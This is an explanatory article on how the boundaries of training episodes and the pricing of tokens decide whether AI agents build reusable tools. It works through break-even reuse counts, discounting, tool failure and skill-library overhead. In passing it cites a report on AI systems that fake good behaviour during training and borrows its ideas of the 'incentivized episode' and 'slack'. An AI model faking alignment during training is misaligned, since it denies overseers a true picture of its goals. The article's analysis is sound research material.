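# Episode boundaries and break-even reuse counts in AI agents' tool-making

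## What an episode is and why it matters for tool-making

An AI agent that has to clean a badly formatted file of customer records can repair it line by line, or it can write and run a parser, a small program that reads such files and puts their contents in order. Writing the parser usually takes more work at the start. If similar files arrive next week, each will take little work to clean, provided that the agent wrote the parser to handle more than the quirks of the first file and that somebody kept it. Whether the agent has any reason to write the more general parser depends on how its designers add up its reward, and in particular on when they stop counting.

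### Agent, reward, return and episode

An agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Most of the agents that write parsers are programs built around a large language model. They read a task, run commands and look at the results. An agent receives a reward from its environment, which is a number that scores how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for adjusting an agent by trial and error so that it collects more reward.

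*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject, gives the name "return" to the quantity that the agent tries to maximize. In the simplest case it is a plain sum of the rewards that follow time step t:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

An episode is a run of time steps that ends at a final step, T, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. In the chapter's definition, each episode also begins independently of how the last one ended, which matters a good deal for tools. A new game of chess, for example, starts from the same position whether the last game was won or lost.

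A tool is code or a written procedure that an agent makes and can call again. Many researchers call this a "skill" instead. *Skill-R1* (2026), a paper on improving skills through reinforcement learning, defines a skill as a reusable procedural artifact that guides the model but sits outside its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A tool library stores tools for later tasks.

In most current work, each task is one episode, so the objective is a per-task objective. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way to train language-model agents, and *SkillGraph* (2026) observes that most agents "treat task as episode" and so learn little from similar problems they have already met.

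### Why a late saving adds nothing to the return

In an invented example, an agent earns 10 points for a clean file and loses 1 point for every thousand tokens it uses (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write). Repairing the file by hand takes 6,000 tokens, for a return of 4. A throwaway script fitted to this one file takes 4,000 tokens, for a return of 6. A general parser takes 9,000 tokens to write, test and run, for a return of 1, but each similar file afterwards takes 1,000 tokens, for a return of 9.

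If the episode is a single file, the throwaway script wins by 6 to 1. On a second file, the parser would earn 3 points more than another throwaway script. That would benefit whoever pays for the work, but those points count toward the second file's return, so they don't change the comparison for the first, however many files follow. If the episode covers three files, the parser earns 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 and three throwaway scripts earn 18, so the parser comes out slightly ahead. The break-even count is the number of files the parser needs to catch up, and its lead grows with each file after that.

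A per-task objective still rewards making tools, since the throwaway script beats working by hand within the task. But the agent has no reason to spend the extra 5,000 tokens on making the script general.

Many training objectives don't penalize token use. Shi and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under that rule, a saving affects the reward only when it determines whether the task succeeds, for instance because the agent would run out of turns without it. Otherwise, the general parser doesn't change the agent's reward.

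An agent that gives no weight to outcomes after its current episode is myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether such agents would be safer, gives the example of a button that a myopic agent would press because it gives +1 in the present episode, even though it gives −10 in the next. The same agent would not build the general parser, which takes extra work now and brings its benefit later. The essay also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Training that rewards only the present episode might produce an agent that cares only about that episode, but is not guaranteed to.

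### The incentivized episode and the intuitive episode

The textbook definition lets the designer say where an episode ends, but a designer can be wrong about what that choice achieves. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, therefore distinguishes two concepts. For a model acting at a given moment, the incentivized episode is the period after that moment which training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". Consequences beyond that period don't affect the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the model's parameters. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, no correction can depend on anything later, so the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months and may well be much shorter.

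The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot, that designers have decided to call an episode and that ends with a reward. Carlsmith thinks this unit is often related to how far ahead training pushes a model to look, because designers tend to pick units after which the environment resets, or units whose actions have no obvious way of affecting the next one. Neither condition holds when an agent keeps a tool library, since a parser written during one task is still there when the next one starts. Calling each task an episode therefore doesn't settle how far ahead training pushes the agent to look.

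The library does not necessarily extend the incentivized episode to cover all the tasks that draw on it. Carlsmith gives a similar case in which each day an agent can either take +1 reward for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. An agent that habitually gives earns more overall, but his understanding, which he calls hazy, is that at least some common algorithms would not teach it to give. On a day without a gift from the previous agent, the update compares 1 for taking with 0 for giving. On a day with a gift, it compares 11 with 10. Taking earns more in both cases, and neither update reinforces the earlier giving that led to the higher reward.

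In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, defecting brings a higher immediate reward, but mutual cooperation brings more than mutual defection. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by half a point on the present step and raised it by one point on the next. An agent that always cooperated would average 0 per step, and one that always defected would average −1/2. They trained agents on the present step's reward only, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. These agents almost always learned to defect, even though always cooperating would have given them a higher average reward.

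The same thing should happen with a library under the method Shi and colleagues use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO runs several attempts at one task (sixteen in their experiments) and makes the choices in the above-average attempts more likely. Suppose one attempt at Monday's task adds a general parser to a library that all attempts share. Every attempt at Tuesday's task then starts with the parser available. All sixteen scores rise, and so does their average, so the differences that drive learning need not favour the parser's maker. Tuesday's scores also adjust only the probabilities of Tuesday's choices. The agent can learn from them to use the parser well, but the update for Monday's decision to write it has already been made.

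Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that an agent starting in a good position might receive more reward than expected, which might reinforce whatever the agent habitually does, including building tools. GRPO seems to prevent this when all the attempts share a library, because the expected reward is the average across attempts with the same starting position.

Shi and colleagues run into the gap directly. The ideal reward for writing a skill, they note, would measure how much it helps on future tasks, but that outcome is "unavailable at training time". They substitute

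$$R^{\text{distill}} = r - \hat{U}$$

where r is the outcome of the present task and Û is the best running success score among the skills that the agent retrieved for it. A success where the library's best offering scores 0.9 earns the writer 0.1, and a success where the best offering scores 0.3 earns 0.7. The rule pays for covering ground that the library covers badly. It pays no more for a skill that later serves fifty tasks than for one that no later task calls for (later results do update the skill's running score, which rewards the agent for selecting it).

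The substitute may still be useful. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, their agent succeeded 97.5% of the time, against 90.8% for the strongest method in their comparison that trained without a skill library. These success rates don't show how general the skills were, or whether using them saved more effort than writing them took.

Some training set-ups favour behaviour that pays off beyond the episode their designers defined. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's updates still counted only the present step. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers rotated learners through different copies of the environment, so that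 a learner that cooperated in one copy left the benefit to the next learner placed there. By analogy, an outer loop that kept the agents with the best late scores would favour agents that build tools, if each had a private library. Sharing one library among many competing agents would probably weaken that incentive.

They also found cooperation without any outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and in three of five runs it settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because the agent's successive moves tended to match, its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed earlier cooperation. That agent could not observe the state it had inherited, but an agent that sees its library at the start of a task can tell whether it is well stocked, so this route to cooperation looks weaker for tool-making. The result is still a good reason to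 test a training process before trusting the label on its episodes.

### Three boundaries

Much of the confusion about episodes and tools comes from failing to distinguish the end of a task, the end of the period whose results earn credit in training, and the point when files and memory disappear.

The first two differ in *RL²* (2016), an early method for training agents that learn quickly. It groups several "episodes" in the same environment into a "trial". The agent's memory lasts from one episode to the next and is erased at the end of the trial. The objective is the reward over the whole trial, so the paper's episodes are shorter than Carlsmith's incentivized episode. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that the agent therefore has to explore its surroundings as fast as possible, since what it learns early raises its reward later. In *Reinforcement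 Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to tools. They chain two similar tasks together, so that a tool made in the first can get credit for success on the second.

The third boundary can involve two kinds of state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates the state of the world from the internal state that an agent keeps about it, and an operator can wipe either one alone. If a parser is still on the disk but the agent has no record of writing it, the agent needs a way to find it again. Libraries can also lose tools without a general reset. When the library of Shi and colleagues reaches its limit of 5,000 skills, it drops the skill with the lowest score, calculated by multiplying the skill's success score by the logarithm of the number of times the agent has selected it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a skill that the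 agent has selected only once scores zero however well it worked. If a tool's second use is a long way off, the library may drop the tool before then.

A later saving affects the agent's incentive to make a tool only if the tool still exists and the credit period is still running when the saving occurs.

| Credit lasts for | Files and memory last for | Case | Implication for tool-making |
|---|---|---|---|
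| One step | Any period | The REINFORCE agents of Krueger and colleagues | Even a tool that repays its cost later in the same task earns nothing for that |
| One task | One task | Training on isolated tasks | Only tools that pay within the task are worth making, and none survive it |
| One task | Many tasks | The library of Shi and colleagues | General tools would help later tasks, but making them earns credit only through a substitute reward |
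| Several tasks | One task | A summed score, with a fresh workspace for every task | The tool disappears before it can repay its cost, so there is no reason to build for later |
| Several tasks | The same tasks | The two-task chain of Wang and colleagues | A general tool is worth making if its savings within the chain cover its cost |
| Several tasks | Longer than the credit | A chain-trained agent whose operator keeps the library for good | Uses after the chain are useful to the operator but add nothing to the agent's reason to build |

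The third row is the case operators are most likely to misjudge. An operator who gives an agent a permanent folder of scripts moves the erasure boundary and may expect the agent to put more effort into making tools. But the folder doesn't change the credit boundary, which was set in training.

### What an objective leaves open

A trained model's behaviour does not depend only on what its objective rewards. Language models learn from large amounts of human code, in which programmers routinely write functions for more cases than the current one, and a model may carry the habit over. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting it, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally. Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for the room that training leaves to goals and habits that get less than the maximum reward. The amount of slack for general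 tools depends on how much making them general reduces the reward. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the model has plenty of turns, training does not correct it for writing elaborate parsers. If each token used lowers the reward, training discourages the habit.

An agent may also write a tool because someone told it to. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier skill-library systems relied mostly on hand-written prompts to make and use skills. A large library in such a system is evidence of how well the model follows instructions, but little evidence of whether its objective gave it a reason to make tools for later use.

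Even a per-task objective can reward generality if the person who assigns the reward looks ahead. Carlsmith describes a supervisor who predicts an action's later consequences and rewards the action immediately based on that prediction. A code reviewer who gives the parser extra points because it looks reusable does this. Carlsmith does not count such predictions as lengthening the incentivized episode, which includes only consequences that have actually occurred and influenced the gradients. The agent then has a reason to write parsers that the reviewer expects to be useful, but its reward still does not depend on how often they are later used.

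## How many uses repay a tool

The general parser in the opening example overtook the throwaway scripts on the third file. The same calculation works for any tool. Let C be the making cost, c₀ the cost of doing a piece of work directly, and c₁ the cost of doing it with the tool. Each use saves c₀ − c₁, so after n uses the net saving is

$$\Delta(n) = n(c_0 - c_1) - C$$

It reaches zero at the break-even count:

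$$n^* = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_1}$$

If the break-even count isn't a whole number, it has to be rounded up, so 4.3 becomes 5 uses. If working with the tool saves nothing over working directly, no number of uses will make up for the work of building it.

If a tool takes 12,000 tokens to make, and a task takes 5,000 tokens directly but 2,000 with the tool, each use saves 3,000 tokens and the tool breaks even at four uses. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of reusable checking programs for web agents, expresses the same calculation as an average per use, c₁ + C/k after k uses. Here c₁ is the 2,000 tokens for each use and C is the 12,000 for making the tool, so the average is 14,000 tokens after one use, 5,000 after four (the same as working directly) and 2,600 after twenty.

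Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEvolver*, a report on a system that revises its own tools while it works, give the net-saving formula above and add that every term must be in one unit, such as tokens or time. Their best measurement is of a tool that checks the brightness of a rendered frame in the Godot game engine. A revision cut the tool's median running time by 30%, from 1,345.68 to 940.92 milliseconds, in three timings of each version on one frame, saving about 0.4 seconds per use. They don't infer a break-even point from their data, because they had no complete record of the resources used to develop the revision and didn't know how often anyone would use it later. If development took ten minutes, the revision would need about 1,480 uses to repay the time, and if it took an hour, about 8,900.

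Zhang and colleagues include failed candidates and evaluation runs in the making cost, and they assign all of it to the task during which the agent did the work. Leaving any of that out would be hard to defend, but the rule puts the whole cost on one task while most of the savings come in others.

### Counting uses and counting reuses

A reuse is any use after the first, so a tool that breaks even at four uses breaks even at three reuses. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. In the benchmark *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents write skills and then use them in fresh runs. *EvoClawBench* reports a "break-even reuse count" that starts from the first run after the skill exists. That run is the skill's first use, so the figure is a count of uses.

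When the first task includes building the tool, the break-even count depends on how many more tokens that task used than direct work would have. Suppose a log shows that an agent used 14,000 tokens on its first task, including writing the tool. That is 9,000 more than the 5,000 direct work would have used, so at a saving of 3,000 tokens per reuse, the tool breaks even after three reuses. Dividing the full 14,000 by 3,000 gives 4.7, which is wrong because the 14,000 already includes one use of the tool at 2,000 tokens.

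Some tools also require recorded runs before they can be made. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that turns recordings of an agent clicking through software screens into a program, and the system needs three recorded runs to do so. The paper therefore reports two counts. The first divides only the resources used to write the program by the saving, and the second adds the resources used for the recorded runs before dividing. In the running example, three direct runs at 5,000 tokens each would raise the tokens needed to make the tool to 27,000 and the count from four uses to nine. The count is four if the runs were real tasks that somebody needed done, since the agent would have used those tokens anyway, and nine if it did the runs only to collect material.

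### The same tool in episodes of different lengths

Suppose each task contains two pieces of work the tool can do, and the agent's reward falls with every token it uses.

| Tasks in the episode | Uses | Tokens, working directly | Tokens, making and using the tool | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 16,000 | −6,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
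| 10 | 20 | 100,000 | 52,000 | 48,000 |

If an episode has only one task, the agent should not make the tool. With two tasks, making the tool breaks even, and with three it saves 6,000 tokens. In every row, the agent spends 16,000 tokens on the first task instead of 10,000, so the tool looks like a waste if only that task is counted.

### Why investment stops near the end

Whether a tool is worth making depends on how many tasks are left in the episode when the agent decides. With k tasks remaining, counting the current one, the tool saves 6,000k tokens and takes 12,000 to make, so there is a net saving only if k is at least three. In a ten-task episode, making the tool in task 1 saves a net 48,000 tokens, and making it in task 8 saves 6,000. In task 9 the agent would break even, and in task 10 it would lose 6,000. Even in a long episode, then, an agent that first meets this kind of work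 in one of the last two tasks has no reason to write the tool.

Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, derive a continuous version for a system whose processors can either answer requests or build tools. Building gives a positive return only if it starts before

$$t^* = H - \tau - \frac{C}{\lambda a u}$$

Here H is the time at which demand ends, τ is how long the tool takes to build, λ is the rate at which suitable requests arrive, a is the fraction of those requests that use the tool, and u is the net value of each use. For an agent's incentives, H is the end of the episode or the end of demand, whichever comes first.

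In the running example, suitable work arrives twice per task and each use saves 3,000 tokens, so the last term comes to two tasks. The formula also includes build time and the share of suitable work on which the agent uses the tool, which the simpler count leaves out. If building the tool takes as long as a whole task, the latest worthwhile start moves one task earlier. If the agent uses the tool on only half of the suitable work, the last term doubles to four tasks.

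The end effect applies less to finishing a tool than to starting one. Wei and colleagues leave out compute already used and count only what is still needed. If the agent has used 8,000 of the 12,000 tokens, finishing takes 4,000 more and two uses save 6,000, so it should finish the tool even in the last task of the episode.

An agent can also save tokens by waiting to make a tool, though usually it doesn't. It loses 6,000 tokens of savings on each task it does without the tool, so waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the tokens needed to make the tool by more than that loss. For example, solving one task by hand might show the agent what the tool has to handle and cut the tokens needed to make it from 12,000 to 5,000. Wei and colleagues find the equivalent in hardware, where their scheduler sometimes does better by waiting for a longer idle period, because building in short bursts means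 repeatedly saving the work and restarting the service.

The end effect is a real loss for an operator who keeps the library after the episode ends. Suppose the work first appears in task 9 and another ten-task episode follows. The agent does the work directly in tasks 9 and 10, then writes the tool at the start of the next episode. Writing the tool in task 9 would have taken the same number of tokens, and using it would have saved 12,000 more. Longer episodes reduce the problem because the unproductive stretch takes up a smaller share of them. It covers all of a two-task episode, a fifth of a ten-task episode and a fiftieth of a hundred-task one.

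### Discounting and episodes that may stop early

So far a token saved in task 10 has counted as much as one saved in task 1. Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay. If γ applies once per task and the tool exists from the first task, its value over T tasks is

$$6{,}000\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) - 12{,}000$$

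At γ = 0.9, the gain from a three-task episode falls from 6,000 tokens to 4,260, and the gain from ten tasks falls from 48,000 to about 27,000. At γ = 0.6, three tasks no longer save enough to offset the tokens spent making the tool, and the agent needs four. At γ = 0.5 or below, no episode is long enough, because the discounted savings never exceed 12,000 tokens.

The discount's effect depends heavily on whether it applies to each action or each task. A factor of 0.99 per action looks mild, but over a task of fifty actions it becomes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. A designer could lengthen an episode to three tasks, expect the agent to start making tools, and see no change because of a discount setting chosen for other reasons.

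A chance that the episode will stop early has the same effect on the average as discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that when the risk of stopping is known and constant, the discount factor γ is the probability that the episode continues for another step. So an episode with a 10% chance of ending after each task calls for the same decision as a discount factor of 0.9. The outcomes differ, though, because a discounted gain still arrives, while an early stop sometimes leaves the agent with a loss. In the example, the episode ends after the first task one time in ten, leaving the agent down 6,000 tokens. Uncertain demand is a harder problem because the agent must estimate how much work will come.

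### A strong model that makes tools for a weak one

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) made early and influential use of this arithmetic in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. They had GPT-4 make the tools and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker and much cheaper, use them.

To make a tool, GPT-4 was given three solved examples of a type of problem and wrote a general Python function for it. If the function failed to run, GPT-4 received the error and tried again. It then wrote tests on three further examples, which checked the function and showed how to turn a question in words into a function call. Cai and colleagues allowed up to three retries in each of these two stages. GPT-4 then packaged the function with the worked calls, and with this package in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed a single call per problem. For a puzzle about arranging five books on a shelf, for instance, the function tried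 every order and returned the one that satisfied all the clues, so GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to translate the clues into code.

At 2023 prices, one call to GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as one to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the ratio is exactly 15 and a GPT-3.5 Turbo call costs one unit, answering a problem directly with GPT-4 costs 15 units and answering it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the tool costs 1, a saving of 14. Suppose, for illustration, that making the tool takes seven GPT-4 calls, with three attempts at the function, three at the tests and one to package the result. The tool then costs 105 units to make. Dividing 105 by 14 gives 7.5, so the tool repays its cost after eight problems.

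With seven making calls, any price ratio of 8 or more gives a break-even count of eight, so the exact ratio hardly matters. The size of the calls might matter more. Cai and colleagues kept the entire history in the prompt at each stage of making, so those calls were probably longer than ordinary ones. If each cost twice as much, the count would be 15, still far below the 240 test problems for each type. Without that doubling, 240 problems cost 345 units with the tool and 3,600 with GPT-4 alone.

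These conditions were favourable because, as the survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out, every example within one of these problem types needs the same single tool. Reuse was therefore certain from the start. The dispatcher, a model that matches incoming problems to tools, matters only once the types are mixed.

The saving disappears if GPT-4 also uses the tool. It then makes one call per problem with or without the tool, so c₀ and c₁ are both 15 units and the break-even formula divides by zero. A function call might take fewer tokens than a chain of reasoning, but the paper's accounting is per call and omits this saving. The scheme saves money because the tool lets a cheaper model do the work.

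Accuracy may still rise. With its own tools, GPT-4 improved from 63.6% to 87.5% on completing bracket sequences and from 90.9% to 99.1% on sorting words, but fell slightly on the book-shelf puzzles, from 88.8% to 86.6%. It improved from 55.6% to 100% on scheduling meetings, but the baseline prompt for that task did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the tool may account for less of the gain.

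The choice of baseline matters just as much for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It already cost one unit per problem without a tool, so the tool saves nothing against that baseline either. But the model solved only 20.4% of the bracket problems alone, compared with 92.2% with the tool. A fair "direct cost" is the cost of the method someone would otherwise use to get acceptable answers.

### Putting a value on better answers

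To include accuracy in the count, somebody has to decide what a correct answer is worth. Wei and colleagues do this by giving each timely correct answer a value W, measured in the same unit as the costs. If the tool raises the probability of success from p₀ to p₁, the break-even count becomes

$$n^* = \frac{C}{(c_0 - c_1) + W(p_1 - p_0)}$$

In the parser example, a success was worth 10,000 tokens. At that value, a tool that raises the success rate from 80% to 90% is worth an extra 1,000 tokens per use, and the running example breaks even at three uses instead of four. If the tool lowers the rate from 80% to 70%, it needs six uses to break even. A drop of 30 percentage points would cancel the saving.

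*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for comparing language models, divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success, so it does not need W. The result is the expected cost of one correct answer, assuming the agent can make independent attempts until one succeeds. If the success rate is 80% directly and 90% with the tool, a correct answer takes an average of 6,250 tokens directly and about 2,222 with the tool, and the break-even count is again three.

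If we apply this measure to GPT-4's results on the bracket problems, the tool would break even on its assumed 105 units after 17 problems, even though it saves no calls. I think this is optimistic because Cai and colleagues ran the tool-using model at its most deterministic setting, where a second attempt at the same problem would most likely repeat the first mistake.

Sometimes a tool's only benefit is higher accuracy. *SkillRevise* (2026) presents a method for repairing skills that language models have written. In its tests, an agent without skills completed 31 of 86 tasks at an average of 36,600 tokens each. With the revised skills, it completed 53 at the same average. Reusing those skills would therefore never save as many tokens as it took to make them, but most operators would still want the 22 additional completed tasks. The paper gives no universal break-even point because that would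 depend on the value of a success and how often the agent reuses the skill.

### Tools that fail, break or need upkeep

An attempt to make a tool can fail and still cost tokens. Ming and colleagues give the expected cost of obtaining a working one as

$$C + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)C_{\text{fail}}$$

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and C_fail is the cost of a failed attempt. This assumes that the agent retries until it succeeds and that each attempt has the same chance. If half of the attempts fail, at 12,000 tokens each, the expected making cost in the example doubles to 24,000 tokens and the break-even count to eight.

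In tests by Cai and colleagues, even the strong model, GPT-4, produced a valid tool in all five trials for only three of the six problem types, and in three of five for the book-shelf puzzles. If a failed trial also takes seven calls, the break-even count for those puzzles rises from eight problems to 13. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as the tool maker, failed all five trials on three types, so its low price per call doesn't help there.

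Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones, since an agent may spend a long time trying to repair a program that will never work. For one of the models Ming and colleagues tested, the median failed attempt cost 6.57 times as much as the median success. But the failures came partly from harder kinds of task, so the ratio doesn't isolate the cost of failing.

A working tool can fail on a particular use, after which the agent has to do the work directly anyway. If that happens with probability q, Ming and colleagues put the saving per use at

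$$s = (1 - q)c_0 - c_1$$

If one use in ten fails, the saving per use in the example falls from 3,000 tokens to 2,500, and the break-even count rises to five. At a failure rate of 60%, the tool saves nothing. The formula assumes that the agent notices each failure. An unnoticed wrong result uses no extra tokens, so the calculation has to include it as lost accuracy.

Permanent breakdowns are worse, because they limit the number of uses a tool can ever have. A program that clicks through an app may stop working when the app's designers move a button. If the chance of such a breakdown is h on each use, the tool lasts 1/h uses on average. On the last use the agent must also do the work directly, so the example tool's expected lifetime saving is 3,000/h − 5,000 tokens. With h at 10%, this is 25,000 tokens, about twice the number used to make the tool. With h at 20%, it is 10,000, which is too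 few to repay the tokens used to make the tool, no matter how long the episode is. The tool breaks even when h is a little under 18%.

Keeping a tool available also uses tokens. In the system of Ming and colleagues, the model reads a list of available programs before each task, so each entry adds tokens to every task, including those that don't need it. Suppose an entry takes 200 tokens. This is trivial for a tool that the agent uses twice in each task. But if the agent uses a tool once in fifteen tasks, listing it takes 3,000 tokens per use, as many as each use saves, and the tool never recovers the tokens used to make it. Ming and colleagues take idle programs off the list but keep them in storage, which uses no tokens.

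### The reward has to put a price on cost

All of these counts assume that the agent loses something when it spends tokens. Write the reward as

$$R = v \cdot \text{success} - \lambda \cdot \text{tokens}$$

where success is 1 or 0, v is the reward for it, and λ is the price of a token. If the tool leaves accuracy unchanged, the price cancels out: it scales the making cost and the savings equally, so the count in the example is four at any positive λ. If the tool changes accuracy, the price matters, because a success is then worth v/λ tokens. Cutting λ to a tenth makes each percentage point of accuracy worth ten times as many tokens.

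When λ = 0, as under the success-only reward of Shi and colleagues, the agent isn't penalized for the resources it uses. It therefore has reason to make any tool that raises its chance of success even slightly, no matter how many resources that takes. The prediction that an agent will build only tools whose benefits outweigh the resources needed to make them doesn't apply to agents trained this way. Whether such an agent builds many elaborate tools or none, its behavior isn't evidence against the break-even formula.

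A hard limit on token use is a weak substitute for a price per token. The coding configuration that Zhang and colleagues describe allows each task 400 steps, 7,200 seconds and 3 million tokens, which is 250 times the 12,000 tokens needed to make the tool in the running example. An agent far below the token limit can ignore how many tokens it uses, but for an agent close to it, those 12,000 tokens might determine whether it finishes the task. *AllocBench* (2026), a test of how agents ration tool-making, instead limits the number of tools, so making one now may mean going without another later. An agent subject to that limit should compare tools with each other, but it has no reason to economize on the tokens each one takes.

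Even with a positive price, whether a tool repays its making depends on which resource is priced. Ming and colleagues weight tokens by price, because providers charge different rates for output tokens and cached input tokens. Wei and colleagues found that, under steady demand for tools, building and reusing them cut the token cost to 0.26 times that of a system that built none, but raised active GPU time to 1.86 times. Those tools would suit a customer who pays by the token but not an operator short of GPUs. In other studies, skills did better on time than on tokens. The skills of Peng and colleagues eventually repaid their making in elapsed time but never in tokens. One skill in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) repaid its latency cost after one reuse and its token cost after about three, relative to a skill written by people.

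In the survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, the same choice reversed the ranking of two methods. CRAFT, which prepares a set of tools in advance, used fewer tokens per problem than CREATOR, which makes a new tool for each problem, but only when the comparison left out the tokens used in CRAFT's one-time preparation. When those were included, CRAFT used more tokens than CREATOR on both problem sets. A reward that covers the use of tools but not their making would favour CRAFT however few problems followed.

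## Deciding to build when future uses are uncertain

The counts so far assume that the number of uses is known, but an agent deciding whether to write a general parser usually doesn't know how many more badly formatted files, if any, will arrive. It needs a reuse forecast, which is an estimate of how many future tasks will call for the tool. The break-even count determines how high that forecast must be to justify building the tool.

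### The forecast a general tool needs

Suppose the agent has to write some tool for the present task anyway, and making it general takes an extra G tokens. Let m be the number of tasks still to come, p the chance that any one of them needs the general version, s the saving when one does, and r the cost that every task bears because the tool is on the agent's list. On average each future task then saves ps − r tokens, so the extra work pays if

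$$m(ps - r) > G$$

In the opening example, every later file needed the parser (p = 1) and listing it added no overhead (r = 0), so two later files were enough to justify building it.

The number of tasks needed to break even rises quickly as the tool becomes less likely to be needed. Take G = 8,000, s = 3,000 and r = 100. If 20% of tasks need the tool, each future task saves 600 − 100 = 500 tokens on average, and the extra work breaks even after 16 tasks. If 5% need it, the average saving is only 50 tokens and breaking even takes 160 tasks, ten times as many for a quarter of the demand. At 3%, the agent loses an average of 10 tokens per task and the tool never breaks even. The extra work can break even only if the share of tasks that need the tool is greater than r/s, which here is one in thirty.

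Solving the condition for p gives the demand that each horizon requires:

| Tasks still to come | Share of tasks that must need the tool |
|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 16 | 20% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 160 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |

As before, m covers only the current episode for the agent, but extends beyond it for an operator who keeps the library. Suppose one task in ten needs the general tool. An agent with ten tasks left in its episode would use 8,000 tokens to build the tool and save only 2,000 on average, so it has no reason to build it. An operator expecting a thousand more tasks would save an average of 192,000 tokens after subtracting the tokens used to build it.

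These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. With 16 tasks and a 20% chance of using the tool on each, the agent should expect 3.2 uses, but it needs four to save more tokens than it spent. If tasks are independent, it gets three or fewer about 60% of the time. A tool that breaks even on average therefore loses tokens in most runs and recovers them in the runs where it is used more often. An agent that learned from a handful of episodes could easily conclude that such tools aren't worth building.

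The agent may also be unsure of p. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 20% or zero, it can plan with the average, 10%, and needs 40 tasks. It does slightly better if it can take an unused tool off the list, since it then no longer incurs r.

### Tools that cost more to keep than they save

The listing cost r caused serious trouble in an older line of AI research, explanation-based learning. There, a program works out why a solution succeeded and turns the explanation into a general rule, whose conditions it must then check repeatedly while solving later problems. A rule can be correct, and even useful now and then, and still slow the program down. Steven Minton studied this "utility problem" in the late 1980s with a planning program called PRODIGY. He measured a rule's utility as the average time it saved multiplied by how often it applied, minus the average time spent matching it. This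 is equivalent to ps − r, and his program discarded rules with negative utility.

Human programmers face a version of the same problem. *A Cost Benefit Model for Systematic Software Reuse* (Rothenberger and Nazareth, 2002) models a library of software components that users have to search. In its example, savings levelled off at roughly 1,000 components, and adding more raised costs without any benefit. That figure comes from a model with chosen parameters, so the levelling-off is more informative than the exact number.

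A skill library can reduce a language-model agent's accuracy as well as use up tokens. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages a large skill library and decides which skills an agent sees before a task. They tested it on the hard part of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When the agent saw everything in a library it had built up during the test, the tasks on which it improved added 3.3 points to the average score, and the tasks on which it got worse subtracted 6.7. If a success is worth 10,000 tokens, as in the parser example, the net loss of 3.4 points for the whole library is equivalent to about 340 tokens per task.

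When a separate model chose the relevant skills first, gains and losses were 6.0 points each. With a library built beforehand from related tasks, this selection step raised gains from 11.3 to 15.3 points and cut losses from 3.3 to 2.0.

Choosing a skill from the library also costs money, though the amount seems to depend little on the library's size. In a separate test of the search step, Liu and colleagues paid about 16 cents per query with GPT-5.5 to search 79,141 skills, barely different from the cost of searching 1,000. The model's first choice was right for 70.7% of queries. Adding one more skill therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of a search, but it makes the right skill harder to find, which lowers the effective p of every tool in the library.

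### Estimates from software engineering

Software engineers have long had to decide whether a component is worth writing for use in other projects, and they have produced numbers for it. Frakes and Terry (1996), in *Software Reuse*, survey the models. The best known, by Gaffney and Durek, sets the cost of writing a component for one product at 1. E is the cost of writing a reusable version, b the cost of fitting that version into a product, and n the number of uses. If reused code makes up a share f of a product, the product's cost relative to writing everything new is

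$$1 + \left(b + \frac{E}{n} - 1\right)f$$

Reuse saves tokens when b + E/n is below 1, which means n is greater than E/(1 − b). This is the break-even formula in different units. The 12,000-token tool has E = 2.4 and b = 0.4, so it breaks even at four uses, as before.

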